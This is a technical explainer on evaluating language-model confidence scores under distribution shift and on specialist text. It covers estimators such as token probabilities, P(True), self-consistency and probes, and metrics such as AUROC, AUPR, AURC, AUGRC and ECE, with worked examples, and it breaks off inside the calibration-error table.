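# Evaluating language-model confidence scores with AUROC and calibration under distribution shift and on specialist text

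## Confidence scores, correct answers and distribution shift

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number attached to one answer, and a higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be correct. People who run these models use the scores to decide which answers to accept, check or discard. Researchers evaluate the scores by comparing them with a record of which answers were right. This comparison is harder under distribution shift, which means that the text in use differs from the text used to choose the scoring method or set the cut-off.

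*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested language models on FinQA, a benchmark of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each question came with an excerpt of text and a table, and the model had to find one to three values and compute a change, a ratio or a share of a total. Qwen3-8B got 69.9% right. If a firm's reviewers could check only one in five of its answers, they would catch 20% of the errors by choosing at random. They would catch 37% by checking the answers with the lowest scores on a simple self-assessment, in which the model judges its own answer true or false. Scores from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations would raise that to 45%, so more than half of the errors would still get through.

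Selective prediction means accepting the answers whose confidence scores are above a threshold and sending the rest elsewhere. In the filings case, the threshold depends on how much time the reviewers have. Other systems fix it in advance. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance-claims prototype that filters extracted data at a default threshold of 0.7 and uses aggregate scores to prioritise claims for human review. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a systematic review, a model judged whether trial reports contained the items on a standard checklist. The review excluded every judgement the model had marked as medium-confidence, about 82,000 out of 887,000.

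Evaluating any of these scores requires a table with one row per answer and three columns: the answer, its confidence score and a label marking it correct or wrong. Wang's models always generated the most probable next token, so each question had exactly one answer to grade. Under a fixed rule, an answer was correct if it was within 2% of the reference number, possibly after multiplication or division by 100 or 1,000. This allowed for a percentage written as a decimal or thousands written as millions, but an answer with the wrong sign never passed. The judge is the rule, metric, model or person that assigns the label. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, regard human judgement as the most reliable option for free text, though automated judges routinely replace it. Any mistakes the judge makes enter the correctness labels and affect every metric calculated from them.

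### How the main estimators work

A confidence estimator is any method that produces the second column.

The **token score** comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 give 0.35; a hundred give about 0.00003. A long correct answer would then score far below a short wrong one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divide by length, which for an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$ gives

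$$\log \tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. Both answers in the example now score 0.9 once the logarithm is undone. That 0.9 is a geometric mean of token probabilities, and as *MARS* (2024) points out, the normalised scores do not form a probability distribution, so nobody should read it as a 90% chance of being right. The score also depends on wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer with different token probabilities.

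**Verbalised confidence** is the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is, often as a number from 0 to 100. It requires only the output text, but the numbers tend to cluster. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically state values between 80 and 100, often in steps of 5. The model in the clinical-trial review produced no low-confidence judgements. With so few distinct values, many answers get the same score.

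**P(True)** comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The evaluator shows the model the question together with its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies instead of the reply itself:

$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}.$$

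P(True) computed from token probabilities is a continuous value, whereas verbalised confidence is a round number. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), classes P(True) among the methods that work from output text alone, but this version needs token probabilities, which not every commercial interface provides.

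**Self-consistency** and **semantic entropy** both rely on repeated sampling. For self-consistency, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The score is the share of samples that agree with the answer being evaluated. Wang drew eight samples, so the score could take only nine values. The method relies on the assumption that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the facts. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this assumption usually goes unstated. It can fail, as when 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA were wrong even though all eight samples agreed with them.

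Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Estimating each group's probability as its share of the samples gives an entropy of 0 when ten samples all have the same meaning, and ln 2, about 0.69, when they split evenly between two meanings. High entropy means low confidence, so the evaluator uses the negative entropy as the confidence score. Unlike self-consistency, semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so it cannot help anyone choose between different answers to it.

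**Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Wang's probe averages the activation vectors at two-thirds of the network's depth over all answer tokens to get $\bar{h}$, then computes $\sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ to answers labeled correct or incorrect. Other trained predictors use different inputs. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", to estimate from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. LARS, a method in Kang and colleagues' survey, feeds the question and answer text and the token probabilities to a small separate network.

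| Estimator | What it reads | Extra computation | Labelled answers needed to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | probabilities of the answer's tokens | none | no |
| Verbalised confidence | a number in the output text | a short further reply | no |
| P(True) | probabilities of "True" and "False" | one more pass over question and answer | no |
| Self-consistency | repeated answers | one full generation per sample | no |
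| Semantic entropy | repeated answers, grouped by meaning | one full generation per sample, plus grouping | no |
| Probe | internal activations | almost none | yes |

### Shift relative to what

What "shift" means for each estimator depends on the last column of the table. A probe has a source domain, the labelled answers used to fit its weights, and a target domain, the different data it is later used on. Wang concludes that the FinQA probe needs retraining for each new task. The other estimators in the table have no weights of their own to retrain. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) draws the same contrast for program code, where output confidence needs no labels and trained predictors keep only part of their lead under shift.

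Even when a confidence score is untrained, the system that uses it may be fitted to data. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes software that reads invoices and order forms field by field, accepts a field if its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and sends the rest to human review. The operator sets a tolerable error rate, and the software chooses λ on held-out labelled documents to keep errors among accepted fields within that rate. Those documents are the source domain for λ, however the score was produced. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise uses "shift" to mean a difference between calibration data and test data, and varies first the language of the questions and then the kind of task.

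The language model also has its own training text, which is often not public. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test natural language processing systems on new data, uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. Many claims that specialist text is "out of distribution" for a large model probably belong in this category. It is safer to state which data was used to fit each probe, threshold or calibration map.

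### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its scale. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

In an example from Matta and colleagues, a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.7. Calibration is perfect because 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. Yet the scores give a reviewer with time for one answer in five no reason to pick any answer over another. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, is exactly 0.5, the value for guessing. Scores can also rank answers well but be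 poorly calibrated. Halving every score from a well-calibrated estimator that ranks well makes the scores far too low but doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration".

Whether confidence scores need to be calibrated or only to rank answers well depends on the decision. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time need only the ranking. Someone who accepts every answer scored above 0.7, on the assumption that 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right, also needs calibration. The insurance prototype needs both because it filters at a threshold and sorts claims for review.

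Calibration also depends on both the score and the set of questions. A constant score of 0.7 overstates accuracy by 30 points on a harder set where the model is right 40% of the time, even though the estimator is unchanged. Matta and colleagues use the extreme case, keeping only the answers that the model got wrong, so any positive confidence is too high.

### The kinds of shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift generally, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ between two sources of data. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, a shift can come from a change in either factor. The literature mostly covers ordinary classification, where $y$ might be the sentiment of a review. For confidence scores, $x$ is the question together with the answer, and $y$ is whether the answer was correct.

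**A change of topic or register** alters $p(x)$. If the same answer to the same question would still get the same mark, this is covariate shift. The NLP review acknowledges that "domain" has no precise definition and uses it for collections of text that differ in subject, style or both. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), for instance, tests systems that pick out names in financial text on news and tweets. Even under covariate shift, the relation between a confidence score and correctness can change, because the score compresses question and answer into one number. For example, answers that score 0.9 might mostly be well-known facts in the source domain but mostly misread tables in the target domain.

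**Difficulty shift** is a change in how often the model is right. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) uses the term for biomedical questions. Every question may be harder, or the mix of questions may have changed to include more calculations and fewer look-ups. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats a change in the mix as a separate category, sub-population shift.

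**A change in the share of wrong answers** has a simple special case called prior-probability shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it as a change in $p(y)$ without a change in $p(x \mid y)$. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu patients are the same as before. Applied to confidence scores, this means that the share of wrong answers rises while the score distributions for right answers and for wrong answers both stay the same.

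In an invented example, a confidence score is either high or low, and three quarters of right answers and one quarter of wrong answers score high. If 800 of 1,000 source answers are right, 600 right and 50 wrong answers score high, so a high-scoring answer has a 92% chance of being correct. If only 400 of 1,000 target answers are right, 300 right and 150 wrong answers score high, and that chance falls to 67%. The chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one stays the same, because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each group. Prior-probability shift therefore damages calibration but not discrimination. A real shift to harder questions may reduce discrimination too, since it can also raise the scores of wrong answers.

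**A change in what counts as correct** is concept shift: $p(y \mid x)$ moves while $p(x)$ stays. The NLP review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint about software and praise for mascara. For confidence scores the judge is the usual culprit. On FinQA, between 58% and 61% of the answers that Wang's rule marked correct passed only because of the rescaling, mostly because the reference was a decimal fraction and the model had answered in percent. A judge without that allowance would cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 70% to under 30%, with every question and answer unchanged. (Readers should watch the term "label shift" here. The NLP review uses it for concept shift, while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* uses it for prior-probability shift.)

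### Why specialist text changes several things at once

Suppose a hospital takes an estimator and a threshold that worked on general trivia and applies them to questions about patient notes. The vocabulary, abbreviations and layout are new, and the model probably gets more questions wrong. The standard of correctness also changes. Accepting answers that are off by a factor of 1,000 suits financial tables, but it would also accept a dose in grams when the patient needs milligrams. According to the NLP review, a change of textual domain often brings a change of labels, and the term "full shift" applies only when $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ change together.

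Comparisons between general and specialist text are hard to interpret. Wang's probe reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 over all answers, against 0.9 to 1.0 in earlier work on plain factual recall. The benchmarks, models, labels and test protocols also differed, so Wang does not attribute the gap to finance.

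## Measuring whether confidence ranks answers: AUROC and AUPR

AUROC, the chance that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one, is also an area, as its full name indicates: area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Both definitions are easiest to follow on a small invented test set of six right and four wrong answers, with these confidence scores:

- Right: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50
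- Wrong: 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30

### AUROC as a curve and as a count of pairs

To draw the curve, the evaluator accepts every answer whose score is at least some threshold $\tau$, then lowers $\tau$ step by step. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines the two rates to record at each step:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

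TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. On the ten answers they move as follows.

| Accept scores of at least | Right accepted (of 6) | Wrong accepted (of 4) | TPR | FPR | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
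| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR and joins the points with straight lines. Perfect scores give a curve through the top-left corner, with an area of 1 under it. Random scores give roughly the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. In this example, the area consists of four strips, one for each wrong answer, each 0.25 wide. Their average heights are 0.25, 0.67, 0.75 and 1, so the total area is 0.667.

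The height of each strip is the share of right answers that outrank that wrong answer. For the wrong answer at 0.90, one right answer scores higher and one ties, which makes 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25. This is why the area equals a count of pairs. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer wins 15 of them, ties 2 and loses 7, which gives (15 + 1)/24 = 0.667. In general, for right answers with scores $s_i^+$ and wrong answers with scores $s_j^-$,

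$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\right].$$

AUROC can range from 0 to 1, though papers often give the range as 0.5 to 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than correct ones, while a value just below 0.5 is usually noise. The random baseline in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), for example, had an AUROC of 0.482.

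### Ties and round numbers

Half credit for ties matters most when a model outputs only a few round numbers as confidence scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. If 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones share a single value, 24% of all pairs are ties, and half credit for them adds 0.12 to the AUROC.

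Some published formulas leave out the half credit for ties. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only the pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher, which gives 15/24, or 0.625, on the ten answers. For an estimator that gives every answer the same score, this formula gives 0, as if every pair were in the wrong order. The paper's code may still have given half credit, as standard software does. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) contains the same formula, but the omission has little effect there because the scores come from probes, whose continuous outputs rarely tie.

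Rounding scores can also raise or lower the AUROC. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorts continuous scores into five categories before comparing them with a method that states confidence in verbal categories. If the ten answers had only two categories, "high" for 0.80 and above and "low" for the rest, the right answer would rank higher in 12 pairs, tie in 10 and rank lower in 2, for an AUROC of 0.708. That is higher than before because rounding turned some pairs in which the wrong answer ranked higher into ties, such as the wrong answer at 0.90 against the two right answers at 0.80. The same rounding would lower the AUROC of scores that order answers well within each category. It is safest to compute AUROC on the scores in the form that users will see.

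When a model states few distinct confidence values, there are also few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to reject 39.7%, because the stated values allowed no threshold in between. They then weighted each digit of the stated number by its token probability. If the model puts 70% on a first digit of 9 and 30% on 8, the tens contribute 87 instead of 90, and the units work the same way. This approximation treats the two digits as independent. It gave the reviews 630 distinct scores, and 98% accuracy then required rejecting only 28.1% of answers. Averaged over four datasets, however, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. An evaluation of verbalised confidence should therefore report the number of distinct values next to the AUROC.

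### AUPR and the choice of positive class

AUROC is the same whether the evaluator uses high confidence to find right answers or low confidence to find wrong ones. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on that choice, so the evaluator has to state which kind of answer is being looked for, called the positive class.

With wrong answers as the positive class, the evaluator flags every answer whose confidence is at or below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the flag catches. The usual way to compute the area is average precision. *Analyzing and predicting short-term substance use behaviors of persons who use drugs* gives the formula

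$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall at the $k$th threshold. On the ten answers, recall rises by a quarter at four thresholds:

- At 0.30, the one flagged answer is wrong, so precision is 1.
- At 0.60, two of four flagged answers are wrong, so precision is 0.5.
- At 0.70, it is three of five, or 0.6.
- At 0.90, it is four of nine, or 0.444.

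The mean of these precisions is 0.636. Flagging at random would give about 0.4, the share of wrong answers.

For the same answers and scores, with right answers as the positive class, the last column of the table above gives the precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each right answer's score, which is (1 + 0.667 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.625 + 0.667)/6 = 0.760, and chance is 0.6.

Both versions appear under the same name in work on language models. Kang and colleagues describe AUPR with correct answers as the positive class, while Yeats and colleagues use it to find errors. For a model that is right 80% of the time, random confidence scores give an AUPR of 0.80 when right answers are the positive class, but 0.80 would be an excellent result when wrong answers are. Readers therefore cannot interpret an AUPR unless the paper states the positive class and the error rate. The paper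 should also state how the area was calculated, because joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives 0.622 for wrong answers instead of 0.636.

### How the error rate changes AUPR

Suppose a detector catches a share $r$ of the wrong answers and flags a share $f$ of the right ones. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

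Suppose a detector flags a fraction $r = 0.8$ of wrong answers and $f = 0.2$ of right answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 320 wrong and 120 right answers, so its precision is 0.73. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong and 190 right answers, so its precision is 0.17. Its AUROC is 0.80 in both cases because it separates wrong answers from right ones equally well, but its average precision for errors falls from 0.66 to 0.15.

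*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition in ECG recordings, concludes that average precision is not comparable between collections with different shares of positive cases. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 at any share. When confidence scores are tested on harder questions, the larger share of errors can raise AUPR for errors even if the ranking is no better. For example, a model that gets 5% of general questions and 40% of specialist ones wrong can have a much higher AUPR on the specialist text, even though its confidence separates right from wrong answers no better there.

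One common correction is to divide AUPR by the error rate, which gives 0.636/0.4 = 1.59 for the ten answers. Yeats and colleagues trained linear probes to detect wrong tool calls, in which a model picks the wrong software function or fills in the wrong values. They tested 18 models on 750 examples each and included only those with accuracy above 80% in the main analysis. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 and an AUPR more than 3.5 times the error rate.

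The ratio $\text{AP}/\pi$ equals 1 at chance, but its maximum depends on the error rate $\pi$. The maximum is 2.5 when 40% of answers are wrong and 20 when 5% are. The detector above has a ratio of 1.65 at the 40% error rate and 2.98 at 5%, so dividing by the error rate overcorrects. Rescaling AP with $(\text{AP} - \pi)/(1 - \pi)$, so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, gives 0.44 and 0.10 respectively, which undercorrects. In Yeats and colleagues' results, probes on larger models beat those on smaller ones by about 2 in the ratio and 0.06 in AUROC. Part of the gap in the ratio could come from larger models making fewer errors. Yeats and colleagues warn that AUPR is noisy for rare types of error, since each type may have only a few examples.

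A cleaner comparison takes $r$ and $f$ at every threshold in each domain and computes precision with the same $\pi$ for both. Differences in AUPR then reflect the rankings rather than the domains' error rates. Because the shared $\pi$ is a hypothetical error rate, a reviewer in either domain cannot use these AUPRs to predict the precision they will see.

### The dispute over rare errors

Many papers prefer AUPR when the class of interest is rare, as errors are for a good model. The main reason, given in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026), is that even a small false positive rate can mean many false alarms among the detections if negative cases greatly outnumber positive ones. For example, the detector at a 5% error rate has an AUROC of 0.80, yet more than four in five of the answers it flags are right. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015),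 adds that a large improvement in finding rare cases may barely change the AUROC. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* counts it as an advantage that the chance level of AUPR equals the share of positive cases, so readers can compare the result with the prior probability of disease.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that rarity makes AUPR the better metric. They first rewrite both areas in the same form. Let each answer have a suspicion score, which is high when confidence is low, and let wrong answers be the positive class. Draw a threshold $t$ at random from the suspicion scores of the wrong answers. Then

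$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right],$$

where FPR is now the share of right answers that the threshold flags. Apart from the fixed factor $1-\pi$, the only difference is the division by the share of all answers flagged. That share is small at strict thresholds, so a false alarm near the top of the suspicion list costs far more AUPR than one near the bottom. In AUROC both cost the same.

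In their second theorem, McDermott and colleagues consider single ranking mistakes, meaning neighbours on the list in the wrong order. They prove that, when no scores tie, correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPR more the higher up the list the correction comes. For example, take six answers ranked from most to least suspicious: right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right. The AUROC is 0.5 and the average precision for errors is 0.45. Swapping either the first two answers or the fourth and fifth raises the AUROC to 0.625. The first swap raises average precision to 0.70, but the second raises it only to 0.50.

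The third theorem covers test sets that mix two groups with different shares of positive cases. When that share is low enough in one group, the correction that most improves AUPR almost certainly involves only cases from the other group. The proof assumes perfect calibration in the low-share group and lets that group's share approach zero. McDermott and colleagues call the calibration assumption one of the result's largest limitations.

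McDermott and colleagues' simulations are less restrictive. When 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, choosing score changes by AUPR favoured the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar positive shares, and the effect grew as the difference between the shares increased. For language models, the two groups could be general text with few errors and specialist text with many. Choosing a confidence estimator by its AUPR on the mixture, with errors as the positive class, would then favour better ranking within the specialist text. McDermott and colleagues consider this preference unfair because their groups are people, but it may be acceptable to a team that mainly wants to catch errors in specialist text.

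They also searched for the source of the general claim and found 424 papers that make it. Of these, 167 give no citation for it, and 135 of the other 257 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) takes the same side and finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUPR is usually lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because it measures something different, and the rarity of a condition does not determine how much harm missing it does. By contrast, Mihelich et al. (2024) conclude in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* that AUPR sometimes deserves priority. They derive the limits that each area places on the other and show that a good AUROC does not guarantee a high AUPR on imbalanced data. The mathematics on the two sides is compatible, because McDermott and colleagues agree that the areas can diverge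 and deny only that rarity alone determines which one to use.

The choice between AUROC and AUPR matters only for imperfect scores, which include those from every confidence estimator in this field. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the lowest false positive rate at every level of recall. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is for a positive case than for a negative one. No other ranking can have a larger area under either curve.

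McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how serious each kind of error is, and for early cancer screening, where the serious mistakes are missed cases near the bottom of the ranked list. They recommend AUPR when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in picking molecules for costly laboratory tests. The ECG study also concerns screening, but it uses average precision as its main metric, because a screening tool works at the top of the ranked list, and reports AUROC as well.

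These positions differ mainly in how many cases the clinic can follow up. A reviewer who can check only one answer in five will check the answers with the lowest confidence, so AUPR for errors suits that job. A team that must catch nearly every error cares most about wrong answers with high confidence, which count least in AUPR.

### What happens at a chosen threshold

Neither AUROC nor AUPR measures performance at the single threshold a system uses. In the six-answer example, both corrections give an AUROC of 0.625, but a reviewer with time to check one answer finds an error after the first correction and none after the second. AUPR distinguishes the two cases, but its values of 0.70 and 0.50 are averages over thresholds, while the reviewer's precision is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

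Rescaling every score changes neither AUROC nor AUPR, as the medical guidance notes, even though a fixed threshold would then accept different answers.

Neither AUROC nor AUPR measures how many errors a score can catch under a limit on false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* aims to maximise recall while keeping the share of false alarms among detections below such a limit. On the ten answers, with a limit of 40%, the best choice is to flag everything scored 0.70 or lower, which catches three of the four errors. Yeats and colleagues fix recall instead. Alongside areas under the curve, they report the share of correct tool calls that a probe flags when it catches 90% of the wrong ones.

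### Risk, coverage and their averages

For selective prediction, the natural quantities describe the accepted answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system does not reject, and selective risk as the average error on that share. For answers that are simply right or wrong,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted answers}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{accepted answers}}.$$

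The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. On the ten answers, a threshold of 0.80 accepts half of them with a risk of 20%. A threshold of 0.90 accepts only three, one of which is wrong, so the risk rises to 33%.

AURC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains it as the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. The AURC here is 0.283, averaged over the possible orders of tied answers. Random scores would give 0.4, and a perfect ranking would give 0.113. A perfect ranking still has some risk at high coverage, because accepting all ten answers means accepting the four wrong ones.

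The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) places an estimator between these two extremes. Kang and colleagues define it with areas under the curve of precision against the share of answers rejected:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{estimator}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Precision here is the share of the remaining answers that are right, or one minus selective risk. On the ten answers PRR is 0.41.

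PRR and AUROC can differ considerably in how they compare the same methods. In Kang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 trivia questions, P(True) and a method that checks answers with web searches had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.772 and 0.779, but their PRRs were 0.509 and 0.673. P(True) may have given more of its very highest scores to wrong answers, which PRR penalises heavily. Tied scores are another possible cause.

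Ties strongly affect PRR on small test sets. Among the ten answers, two ties are between a right and a wrong answer. PRR is 0.52 if the software places the right answer first in both ties and 0.29 if it places the wrong answer first in both. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that LM-Polygraph, a widely used evaluation library, moves the threshold past one answer at a time even when several share a score.

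They also examined the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. Code that computes the area under this curve often joins the points with straight lines. With that method, self-consistency with four samples, which can take only a few values, ranked first of five methods with an area of 0.808. With a stepwise curve, which changes only at thresholds that exist, its area fell to 0.683 and it ranked last. Token scores had an area of 0.723 with both curves.

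A convention at the end of the curve probably explains much of that fall. Accuracy counts as 1.0 once every answer has been rejected. Suppose 80% of answers share the top score and 75% of them are right. A straight line climbs from 0.75 to 1.0 across that whole stretch and adds 0.10 to the area. Rejecting answers at random within the group would leave the expected accuracy at 0.75. (Merdjanovska and colleagues describe the usual AUROC calculation as stepwise too, but on the ROC curve straight lines are correct, because they amount to half credit for ties.)

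Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to AURC itself in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted answers, so an error near the top of the confidence ranking counts at many thresholds where few answers are accepted. Among ten answers, moving a wrong answer from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by 0.011.

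As a result, AURC can give a better score to a system with lower accuracy and poorer confidence ranking than its rival. This happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, because the rival made a few errors at very high confidence on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The same problem can arise with free-text answers whenever the judge marks a confident right answer as wrong. The criticism also applies to PRR, which for right-or-wrong labels is one minus a version of AURC rescaled between its best and random values. Traub and colleagues show that such rescaling does not remove the flaw.

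Their alternative divides by the total number of answers at every threshold. This generalised risk is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, and AUGRC is the area under its curve against coverage. Each step that a wrong answer moves down the ranking then improves the metric by the same amount. AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

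For the ten answers, this gives 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 16% of the answers are errors that the system lets through. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The comparison did not include language models, but the formula applies to any set of right and wrong answers.

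AUGRC depends partly on accuracy, so it cannot isolate how a shift affects confidence. With the same AUROC of 0.667 and an accuracy of 95%, AUGRC would be 0.017. AURC has the same limitation. Both metrics are suitable for choosing between complete systems tested on the same questions.

The table below matches metrics to practical questions. None of these metrics measures calibration, which requires a metric such as the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score.

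| Practical question | What to report | On the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does confidence separate right from wrong, and as well in one domain as in another? | AUROC in each domain, with the model's accuracy | 0.667, at 60% accuracy |
| A reviewer can check one answer in five. How many errors will the reviewer find? | Recall among the lowest-scored fifth | 1 of 4 |
| How many flagged answers will really be wrong? | Precision at the threshold, for the error rate expected in use | 0.60 when flagging scores up to 0.70 |
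| Which estimator puts errors at the top of the review list, if the reviewer's capacity is unknown? | AUPR for errors, on one test set, with the error rate | 0.636, where chance is 0.4 |
| How many accepted answers will be wrong? | Selective risk and coverage at the threshold | 20% of the half scored 0.80 or more |
| Which model and estimator together let the fewest errors through, if nobody has set a threshold? | AUGRC | 0.16 |

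## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy: ECE and the Brier score

The ten invented answers have a mean confidence of 0.705, but only six are right, so the scores are 0.105 too high on average. This average hides most of the mismatch, because scores that are too low for some answers cancel out scores that are too high for others.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram shows where the mismatch lies. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. A bin on the diagonal is calibrated, and a bin below it is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the distances from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

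$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice. With these bins, the ten answers give the following.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
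|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
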